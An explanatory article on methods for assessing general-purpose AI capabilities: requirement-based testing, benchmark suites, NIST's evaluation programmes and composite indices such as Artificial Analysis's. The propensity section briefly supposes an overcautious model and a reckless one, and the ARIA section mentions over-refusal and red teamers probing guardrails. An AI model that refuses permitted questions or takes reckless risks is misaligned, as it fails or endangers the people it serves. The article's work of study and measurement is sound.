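# Four ways of assessing what general-purpose AI can do, and the search for common standards

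## What a capability assessment is, and who carries it out

A capability assessment is an attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, usually because somebody has to decide whether to buy it, release it or put limits on it. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the hardest to assess. Developers train these networks on broad data, and people then use them for many tasks, most of which nobody fixed in advance. Evaluators have not agreed on how to assess these models, or even on what they should be trying to find out.

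Four schools of evaluators (groups that share goals, methods and vocabulary) would each rephrase the question of whether a given model can do a software engineer's work. An engineer who works in testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) asks whether the model meets a stated requirement, such as resolving a company's routine bug reports without breaking anything else. Someone who runs benchmark suites, which are fixed collections of tasks with scoring rules, asks how the model ranks against its competitors. A dangerous-capability evaluator asks how much harm someone could do, at most, with the model's programming skill, mainly by breaking into computers. A psychometrician asks which underlying abilities explain the model's results.

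Assessments can give different answers without anyone having made a mistake. A model might top the rankings and still fail to meet one company's requirement. Shared vocabulary makes these differences harder to see. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean testing whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms that adopt AI use the same term for checking whether it can automate a task.

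### The basic terms

A model is the trained network, and a system is that network together with its tools, instructions, safeguards and users. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is a model. A coding assistant that lets Opus 4.5 open a company's files and run its tests, but makes it ask an engineer before deleting anything, is a system. Customers only use systems, but many published scores are labelled with just a model's name. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written separate advice on testing whole systems.

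The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and memory, and records its answers. Many authors call it a "scaffold". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. The same model, Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

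Capability is what a model can do under given conditions, and propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased about gender or age. It can find the best allocation when it isn't given those facts, but produces unfair ones when it is. Similarly, a coding model may be able to write thorough tests but usually leave them out. Greater capability raises the chance of success, whereas a propensity can lower it by being either too weak or too strong. Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but an overcautious model would choose the first and a reckless one the third.

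A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not have shown it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this as the difference between competence and performance. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. If a model refuses a task or misreads the instructions, for example, the evaluator rewrites the prompt and tries again. How far to take this depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives guidance from the government institutes of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends scoring every model's answers by the same rules, but says that whether to give every model the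 same prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An unsuitable prompt hides what a model could do, and a prompt tuned too closely to the test can also distort the result.

A construct is an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Programming ability is one example, since people can observe only which bugs a model fixes or fails to fix. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses mazes to illustrate the difference between performance on a test and the underlying ability. The share of mazes a system solves depends as much on how difficult the mazes are as on the system. By contrast, the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve describes the system itself, and should stay the same if the evaluator uses different mazes.

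Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test result. Burden imagines a dog taking a written intelligence test designed for humans. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, and the score is useless as a measure of the dog's intelligence, even if the test works well on people. The Network distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether the results carry over to real conditions). With the software engineer's job, the more likely mistake is to infer too much from success. A high score on short, self-contained bug fixes is good evidence that a model can fix such bugs, but weak evidence that it can maintain a large product for a year.

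People often confuse two senses of reliability. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two identical runs of one model, in the same harness, on the same 15 customer-service tasks. The model completed 11 tasks in the first run (a score of 0.733) and 13 in the second (0.867). For a system, reliability means how dependably it performs. An assistant that botches one job in ten is unreliable, even if the test behind that figure would give the same result every time.

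A measurement can also be reliable for one conclusion and unreliable for another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied public leaderboards for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the rankings was at least 0.935 for complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A buyer choosing between finished products can therefore place some trust in the rankings, but anyone who wants to know which model is better should be more careful.

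### Why general-purpose models are hard to assess

Unlike the maker of a brake controller, the maker of a general-purpose model can't usefully write down what the product is for. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes validation as checking that a product meets the requirements of its intended use, and adds that this is only possible when the evaluator knows the use and its context. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who understand the model but rarely see what resellers and customers will do with it, and customers, who know the job but lack the developer's technical insight.

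Evaluators can't test everything, because users can combine tasks as they please. Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin. The number of test cases needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If each feature has ten settings, testing every combination takes a thousand cases for three features and ten billion for ten. Evaluators also can't safely assume that a system that passes the hard cases will pass the easy ones. Burden asks what to make of a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur.

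Results also depend on the harness. The same weights (the numbers inside the network that training has set) behave differently in different harnesses, and the difference is not a constant that can be subtracted. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports tests of four models on banking conduct rules. One of them, qwen3.8-flash-next, came first when the harness included a reviewer, with 93.6% of cases correct, and last when it could reach the rules only through search, with 82.1%. The exact ranks are not very reliable because the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap, but the drop in that model's own score was statistically significant. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one, a difference that reflects how the harness was connected to the benchmark more than it reflects intelligence.

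The choice of harness may affect scores less as models improve, but the evidence is weak. Among the software-engineering scores in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the older GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while Anthropic's Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, the Opus range combines two models, and scores have less room to vary when a model already solves three quarters of the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 solves about half the tasks, the gap between harnesses is still nearly ten points.

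Models also change within months. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists scores of 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% for Opus 4.5 in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic released both models in 2025. Harnesses change even faster, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that the popular ones ship more than two releases a day. An assessment that takes half a year to plan, run and publish may describe a product its readers no longer use.

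### The four schools

Analysts drew the boundaries between the schools, and many evaluators work across them. The best-known classification of the field, by Burden and colleagues, has six groups, including these four.

TEVV comes from software and systems engineering, where people check a product against a written specification before anyone relies on it. Test engineers, certifiers and procurement staff use it to decide whether to accept a system as fit for a particular job, including in fields like autonomous driving. In one recent example, the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, plans to work with NIST to assess AI tools before federal agencies use them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes help with choosing benchmarks and hands-on testing within real federal workflows, which is close to what validation means.

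Benchmark suites come from machine learning research, where researchers have usually compared methods using a shared dataset and a common scoring rule. Researchers and AI developers run most of these suites, for people who have to choose between models or want to follow the field's progress. Governments also assess AI capabilities. Defense One (2026) reports on AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary NIST programme with common data, metrics and scoring. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

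Dangerous-capability evaluation grew out of computer security and, for biological and chemical weapons, the life sciences. Developers' safety teams and government institutes do much of it, to help decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Evaluators often want the safeguards off because they are testing for the worst case. The main US government centre for this work, part of NIST, was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

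The psychometric school borrows from psychology and educational testing, and most of its members are academics, many of them cognitive scientists. No single decision depends on their work as directly as a purchase depends on an acceptance test. They aim to predict how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tried yet. Burden compares this to university admissions, where universities use test scores to predict how applicants will do later.

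Plenty of work belongs to more than one of these schools, and NIST's work spans all four. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI prepared in partnership with CAISSI. DualChem has the form of a benchmark, but its purpose is to learn how much a model helps a user with chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. In its report AI 800-3, NIST uses the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of individual items on three popular benchmarks, as a psychometrician would.

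### What counts as a standard

An assessment standard is a document that specifies how to conduct or report an assessment, so that competent evaluators work in comparable ways and readers can tell what their results mean. People use the word "standard" loosely, for documents that vary greatly in how binding they are.

Voluntary guidance is the least binding. An institute publishes what it considers good practice, and evaluators choose whether to follow it. The Network's document is one example. Another is NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026 and acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The newest is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which appeared on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. SI stands for super intelligence, and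 uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system.

A consensus standard is a text that committee members negotiate until they broadly agree on it. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. NIST has begun to write "zero drafts", proposals that a US committee can take to SC 42. NIST expects these drafts to change, and acknowledges in its 2025 outline that once it hands over a draft, it will have no more influence than a typical contributor. Compliance with a consensus standard is also voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

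The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" to evaluate them, with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks. Determining whether a model has such capabilities also requires an evaluation, using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Act leaves others to decide what is appropriate, so guidance and consensus standards are still needed. The Network notes that the EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which fills part of the gap. Burden and colleagues also point out that the Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for identifying the risks it poses, so benchmark researchers and dangerous-capability evaluators could read the requirement differently.

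## Tests against stated requirements: the TEVV tradition

The software and systems engineers who developed TEVV often draw their work as a V. The left arm runs down from the customer's needs, through the requirements for the whole system, to the design of each part. The right arm runs back up from tests of single parts, through tests of parts joined together, to the customer's acceptance test. Engineers run each test against what they wrote at the same level on the left. The strictest branch of this tradition, formal software verification, replaces trials with mathematical proof. Burden and colleagues trace the TEVV school to that branch and describe its central aim as assurance, meaning a guarantee of, or at least a bound on, how well a system will perform under various conditions.

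Armed forces divide testing into developmental and operational. Developmental testers work with engineers while they build a system. Operational testers have the intended users try the finished system in conditions as close to real operations as they can safely arrange. The US Department of Defense now has AI guidance for both, with *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covering operational tests and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covering developmental ones. On the civilian side, NIST started with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations on thousands of systems, according to its page *SI measurement and evaluation*. Fingerprint matching suited the method well because the system had one job and every pair of prints had a right answer.

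### The four terms

People often don't distinguish between the four terms in TEVV. NIST's *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), which is still an outline, defines each one separately, based on existing ISO standards.

Evaluation, the umbrella term, means using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria. Verification is evaluation against a specification, which checks whether the developers built what they were told to build. Validation is evaluation against an intended use, which checks whether the product does what a particular user needs. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for determining something measurable. An evaluator can use tests for verification or validation, and can also use other methods, such as interviews with users.

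The specification for the coding assistant that has to resolve a company's routine bug reports might require that every existing software test still passes after a fix. The supplier verifies the assistant on that point by confirming that the tests still pass. If the company then finds that its engineers can't follow the assistant's changes well enough to approve them, so that fixes wait in a queue for a week, the assistant has failed validation despite passing verification.

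### From intended use to a verdict

A test against requirements starts with the intended use. Suppose the company wants the assistant to handle routine bug reports in its billing software, with an engineer approving each change. It turns this into a requirement that the assistant resolve at least 99% of such reports without breaking anything else. "Resolve" is too vague to score, so the testers need a measurable criterion. They might count a report as resolved if a test that reproduces the bug fails before the change and passes after it, and all the other tests still pass.

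This step usually leaves something out. For example, a change can pass every test and still charge a customer twice if nobody wrote a test for double charging. According to NIST, an evaluator who simplifies a concept may measure it more consistently but learns less about the product, which makes the measurement less valid. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator can either break down into metrics that software can score or measure as a whole by surveying users.

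The testers then need a sample of operating conditions, which here means reports like the ones the assistant will receive, in roughly the same proportions and including the badly written ones. The simplest way to get them is to draw at random from last year's reports, leaving out any that the model could have seen in training. The testers fix the model version, the harness and the settings, run the assistant once on each report and apply the criterion. The outcome is a pass or a fail, with a stated level of confidence.

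That verdict applies to the version they tested, in the use they sampled. If the supplier updates the model, or the company moves the assistant to its payroll software, the testers have to decide how much of the work to repeat. NIST considers all evaluation results time-bound, especially those for AI, because the surroundings change and some systems keep learning after release. Some harnesses have new releases every day, so a company using one has to either freeze its version or keep testing if it wants the verdict to stay current.

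### How many trials a claim needs

Assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of success, p. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is then pⁿ. To show 99% success at 95% confidence, the testers need a run of successes so long that an assistant with a true success rate of 99% or less would manage it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

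To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% success, they need 2,995. Dividing three by the allowed failure rate gives approximately the same numbers, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Testers can allow a failure if they decide this before they start, but they then need more trials.

| Success rate to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure |
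|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the assistant is good enough. An assistant with a true success rate below 99% has less than a one in twenty chance of passing. The test also often fails assistants that meet the requirement. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and even one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails the test about one time in four.

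The guarantee no longer holds if a team can keep retaking the test. Suppose its assistant gets just under 99% of reports right, and after each failed test the team makes a trivial change to the prompt and tries again on 299 fresh reports. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in twenty attempts is about 64%. A buyer who sees only the successful run cannot tell that earlier ones failed.

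A mismatch between the sample and actual use is more serious than any of this. The formula applies only to the population that the testers sampled from. Suppose all 299 test reports concern small faults in a single file, but one in ten reports in practice involves several files, and the assistant resolves only 70% of those. Even if it resolves 99% of the rest, its overall rate is 96.1%, so it fails almost four times as often as the requirement allows. Testing another 2,995 single-file reports would make the company more confident without revealing the problem.

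Near-copies cause a similar problem. If the testers produced their 299 reports by rewording 30 originals, and the assistant treats every version of a report alike, they have in effect run only 30 trials. Thirty successes in 30 trials support a claim of about 90%, not 99%.

### What breaks with a general-purpose model

Nobody can write a complete list of requirements for a general-purpose model, and some of the requirements people most want can't be tested this way. NIST acknowledges that evaluators can't turn some objectives into testable criteria, and that TEVV methods may never fully settle heavily debated matters such as ethical behaviour. A requirement can also be precise but cover the wrong thing. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its system is secure but writes criteria only for the model. Its findings leave out the surrounding servers and software,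 which an attacker may find easier to break into.

Sampling needs a bounded operating domain. The developer of a self-driving car can restrict it to certain roads, speeds and weather, then draw test journeys within those limits. A general-purpose model receives whatever people type, and the mix shifts as they discover new uses. Testers can still collect 299 prompts, but there is no fixed population for them to represent. People also adapt to the system, and NIST warns that a component that seems to work well in an evaluation may do worse in deployment, where people interact with it differently.

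Engineers normally keep the number of tests manageable by dividing a product into parts and testing each one. If three parts with ten states each do not affect one another, 30 tests cover what would otherwise take a thousand. A brake controller can be divided this way into sensors, valves and software, but nobody can isolate the part of a language model that fixes bugs and test it separately. The systems that companies build on top of models are not much easier to test in parts, because the model's unpredictable behavior makes its effect on the other parts hard to work out. According to NIST, unit tests (of single parts) and integration tests (of parts joined together) are often difficult to apply to AI systems, or need adapting.

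Formal verification would avoid the sampling problem, since a proof covers every case. It means proving that, for every input in a defined set, a neural network's output has a certain property, such as never advising a pilot to turn towards an oncoming aircraft. Researchers have done this for networks of a few hundred units. A common type of unit either passes its signal on or outputs zero, so each extra unit can double the number of patterns that a proof may have to cover. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ patterns, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Proof software rules out most of these patterns in bulk, but large language models have billions of weights. NIST judges formal verification of large models "not generally achievable". A proof also needs a mathematical statement of the property, and nobody has one for properties such as giving sound legal advice.

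Burden and colleagues say the difficulty arises because TEVV's guarantees require deep knowledge of how a system works, and nobody has that knowledge for many state-of-the-art systems. Defence testers have reached a similar view. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, states in slides on the Pentagon's developmental guidebook that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components and AI-enabled systems.

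### Why narrow systems can still pass

Engineers have a good reply to this. A company deploys even a general-purpose model for a specific purpose, and it knows that purpose. The billing company has everything validation requires, namely a year of old bug reports to sample from, a criterion, and an engineer who approves each change. The model's other abilities don't matter as long as nobody uses the bug-fixing assistant for them.

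The argument holds only if the system is narrow in practice. Labeling it "for billing bugs only" doesn't limit its operating domain if employees can type anything into it. The company has to enforce the limits, for instance with a harness that accepts only reports from the billing queue and passes anything unusual to an engineer. The testers must also check that the harness works, because it is part of the system they are validating.

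The method also can't rule out very rare failures in practice. If one wrong answer in a million could kill someone, showing by testing alone that the system is safe enough takes about three million trials without a failure. Trials drawn from ordinary use are weak evidence of how the system will handle an attacker, who doesn't pick inputs at random. For these cases, engineers limit what the system can do and have people check its work before it takes effect.

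Within those limits the reply succeeds, and it is the best thing TEVV offers a buyer. It helps a regulator less, because even if a thousand companies each validated a system built on the same model, their results would not show what the model could do for someone who had removed all the companies' restrictions.

### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), which began in July 2026, addresses one weak point in the procedure, the risk that a model has already been trained on the test data. Under NIST's (2026) road map, a data provider submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed environment. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its task, and the developers learn how their models compare on questions they couldn't have trained on.

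In the first three tests, the model receives text and images and responds in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that hold individual electrons. NIST scores these by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the model's answers and the correct ones. The second test has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome and uses the average error rate. The third has 3,000 trials on recognising public safety events in images and uses a detection cost function, which typically weights missed events and false alarms by how serious each kind of mistake is.

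None of the three has a pass mark. NIST plans to publish scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a leaderboard. So in its own terms, AITE does testing and evaluation but not verification or validation, and it resembles a benchmark suite. It could become validation if, for example, a genetics laboratory submitted its own data and stated in advance what error rate it could accept.

Ten thousand independent trials are enough to keep the margin of error on an error rate to about one percentage point or less. It is less certain what the scores represent, and NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST hopes that some generalisation will be possible once there are many datasets. The programme is still far from that point, since it launched with results from one model and aims for hundreds of tasks. Its timetable depends on capacity and on how many outsiders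 take part.

### ARIA's three levels of testing

NIST's other programme examines applications as people use them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each of the three scenarios used a harmless task to represent a more serious risk. An application that had to discuss television series without giving away the plot stood in for one that guards private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and a travel planner represented the risk of confidently stated falsehoods.

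Each scenario had a requirement, called a guardrail. In the pilot report, NIST (2025) counts it as a violation if an application either releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. Counting both is sensible for a chatbot, because a television guide that refused every question would score perfectly if only releasing prohibited content were a violation.

NIST tested at three levels: with a fixed set of prompts, with red teamers who tried to break the guardrails, and with ordinary users who had a goal but no script. Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. Even on such everyday subjects, it was often hard to tell whether an application had met its requirement. The annotations that NIST lists as non-calibrated record 185 violations, 445 cases with no violation, and 111 cases the annotator couldn't determine. The calibrated annotations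 record 49 violations and 218 cases with none. Among definite answers, the violation rate is 29% in the non-calibrated set and 18% in the calibrated set. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole gap.

NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts but 2.88 with red teamers and 2.36 with ordinary users. The meal planner scored highest on the fixed prompts, at 6.30, compared with 3.39 with red teamers and 2.80 with users. In each of the report's three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three level scores, so a good result at one level doesn't offset a bad one at another.

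These numbers are meant to illustrate a method, not to rate products. The meal planner's fixed test had just eight prompts. Eight successes in eight independent trials would show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 69%, and these prompts were not independent, since several continue from the previous one. ARIA also uses "validity" to mean the degree to which an application's output met the requirements of its intended use, which is a property of the product, while elsewhere in the field validity is usually a property of the test.

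NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. A month earlier it had released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. Both leave the organisation to set the requirement, which is necessary if validation depends on how the system will be used.

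### Defence guidance and a medical pilot

Defence testers can no longer test systems comprehensively, so they now ask for more than a list of passes. According to CSIAC's slides, testers will still measure the models, but evaluation will also describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks beyond the conditions tested. According to the same slides, this will change the cost and schedule of tests, and what testers need to know. It also makes the conclusions less certain, because testers have to predict how a system will behave in untested conditions, and they need some theory of the system to base those predictions on.

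Experts from rival countries agree on much of the rest. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese specialists worked on for nearly two years, outside official channels. Its 22 practices include gathering data in conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, assessing the whole system as well as its parts, and looking for hazards again before a military moves a system to a new context. For language models, the group says that fine-tuning and retrieval (letting a model look things up in a store of documents) need special attention, because either can change how a system behaves after the original tests. Its advice is not binding, and most of it would be familiar to a test engineer who had never worked on AI.

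In one pilot, the Pentagon tested language models for a narrower use, military medicine. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's partners found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases that could affect the military's healthcare system. Officials disclosed little else. A count of vulnerabilities helps the people who have to fix them, but it isn't a failure rate, because it depends on how many people searched and for how long. To validate a model for summarising patients' notes, for example, the department would also need a stated requirement and a representative sample of notes.

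## Averages over many tasks: benchmark suites and composite indices

Most people choosing between models don't have a written requirement or a year of old bug reports to test on, so they look at a ranking. The method behind these rankings dates from the mid-1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding several teams to build speech recognition systems. Teams had usually tested on their own recordings with their own vocabularies, so nobody could tell whether a 5% error rate in one laboratory was better than 10% in another. DARPA and the agency that is now NIST set a common task, in which every team trained on the same recordings and then transcribed the same new ones. NIST scored the transcripts by a single metric, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken), and each team could see the others' results.

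### Why shared conditions matter

The common task method works like a controlled experiment. A score depends on the system, the test items, the scoring rule, the harness and luck. If two systems are tested on the same items with the same scoring rule and harness, any difference in their scores must come from the systems themselves or from luck.

Testing models on the same questions also reduces the role of chance in comparing them. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and another answers 570. If each model had been given its own random set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the three-point gap (the typical size of chance variation) would be about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. When both models are given the same 1,000 questions, they will mostly get the same ones right and wrong. If only the first model is right on 60 questions and only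 the second is right on 30, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, and the gap is more than three times that.

In the 1980s the teams shared training data too, so a better score suggested a better method. Developers of general-purpose models choose their own training data and rarely publish it, so evaluators can't tell how much of a better score comes from the method and how much from the data. Identical test conditions can also suit one model more than another. In the banking tests, changing the harness moved one model from first place to last.

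In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the method to compare language models across a much wider range of subjects. Their benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has almost 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3 got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The overall score was a single percentage that was easy to quote, and for several years developers routinely reported it when they launched a model.

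Developers could still choose which benchmarks to report. When Stanford researchers released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in 2022, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The researchers ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that to 96%. HELM measured accuracy and six other properties, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and toxicity. To rank the models, HELM counted how often each one beat the others. This avoids adding up percentages that mean different things, but a narrow win counts as much as a huge one, and adding a new model can change the order of the old ones.

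### From answers to one number

Most composite indices add up percentages. Developers and buyers closely watch one such index, the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests models. Version 5, launched in October, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%.

Artificial Analysis first has to score each item. Its AutomationBench-AA test consists of 657 office workflows. A model's score on each workflow is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks a guardrail. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% when the company introduced the test in September, but it would have scored 41.6% on the same runs if only workflows with every objective completed had counted. The scoring rule also seems to affect which models come next. The company lists Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 behind Astra under partial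 credit, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 under all-or-nothing scoring.

The next step is to average over items, often with several attempts at each. Extra attempts reduce the effect of a model's inconsistency but, like the reworded bug reports, they don't broaden the sample of tasks.

Then the evaluator has to put the benchmarks on a common scale. One option is to subtract what guessing would earn. If 25% on MMLU counts as zero and 100% stays at 100%, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 25.2%. Other results aren't percentages to begin with. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces Elo ratings like those in chess, partly from language models comparing pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis converts them with a fixed formula and cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

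score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 converts to 0.656. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so this adds 9.8 points to the model's score. Dividing by 1,500 instead would have added 13.1 points for the same rating.

Finally, the company multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at launch with 58, one point ahead of Astra. Opus 5.5 is four points ahead on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a model's changes. Astra is four points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. Each test has a weight of 15%, so the two leads cancel out. Nobody can prove which weighting is right, and moving all of FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the gap between the two totals by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, roughly enough to put it first.

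### How a ranking can reverse

Rescaling benchmark scores can change the order of the models even if the weights stay the same. Suppose model A scores 90 and 40 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 80 and 48. With equal weights, A leads by 65 to 64. Now suppose half the items in the second benchmark are found to be impossible to pass, so the highest achievable score is 50. Dividing the second scores by this ceiling turns 40 into 80 and 48 into 96, and B leads by 88 to 85.

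Dividing scores on the second benchmark by a ceiling of 50% has the same effect on the ranking as doubling that benchmark's weight. A is ten points ahead on the first benchmark and eight behind on the second, so B ranks higher once the second has more than 1.25 times the weight of the first, which happens with any ceiling below 80%. An evaluator who knows the ceiling has a good reason to correct for it, but usually nobody knows it until someone audits the benchmark.

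The result also depends on the kind of average. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for any weakness in another, a property called compensability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), because a system that can't remember anything isn't general however good its mathematics is. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

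Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more a weak area pulls down the result, until only the lowest score counts.

| Way of combining the two scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65 | 64 |
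| Arithmetic mean, second benchmark divided by a ceiling of 50 | 85 | 88 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 62 |
| Harmonic mean | 55 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 48 |

If models are ranked by geometric mean, dividing one benchmark's scores by the highest achievable score doesn't change their order, because it multiplies every model's mean by the same factor. Subtracting the score expected from guessing can change the order.

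Fourati averages the results for all values of the exponent p from −1 to 1. He applies this method to scores that other researchers had given two models in ten cognitive areas. GPT-4's score falls from 27% on the arithmetic mean to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%.

These lower figures depend on how zeros are handled, which has little to do with intelligence. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%, and few tests could distinguish a true score of 1% from one millionth. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales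 can be close by coincidence.

His objection to the arithmetic mean still holds for some uses. An assistant that has to read a chart, remember it and reason about it can fail at any of these steps, so a weakness in one should count heavily. But a company that can send each task to a different model doesn't need any one model to be good at everything.

### A year of changes to one index

Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of its index for 2026, including minor ones. The first, version 4.0, replaced three older tests that, according to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in...* that the top score fell from 73 to 50. GPT-5.2, which AIgazine had listed at 73 on the old version, led the new one. Later versions also changed other models' scores.

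| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 (v3.0) | 50 (v4.0) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (v4.1) | 50 (v4.3) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1) | 51 (v4.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (v4.3) | 57 (v5) |

In version 4.3 of the index, Fable 5.1 scores 53 and Fable 5 scores 50. Fable 5 scored 60 in June under a different version, so comparing that score with Fable 5.1's 53 in September would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had made its model worse. Raschka, who reuses the scores in an online gallery of models, therefore checks the index version and stores the date.

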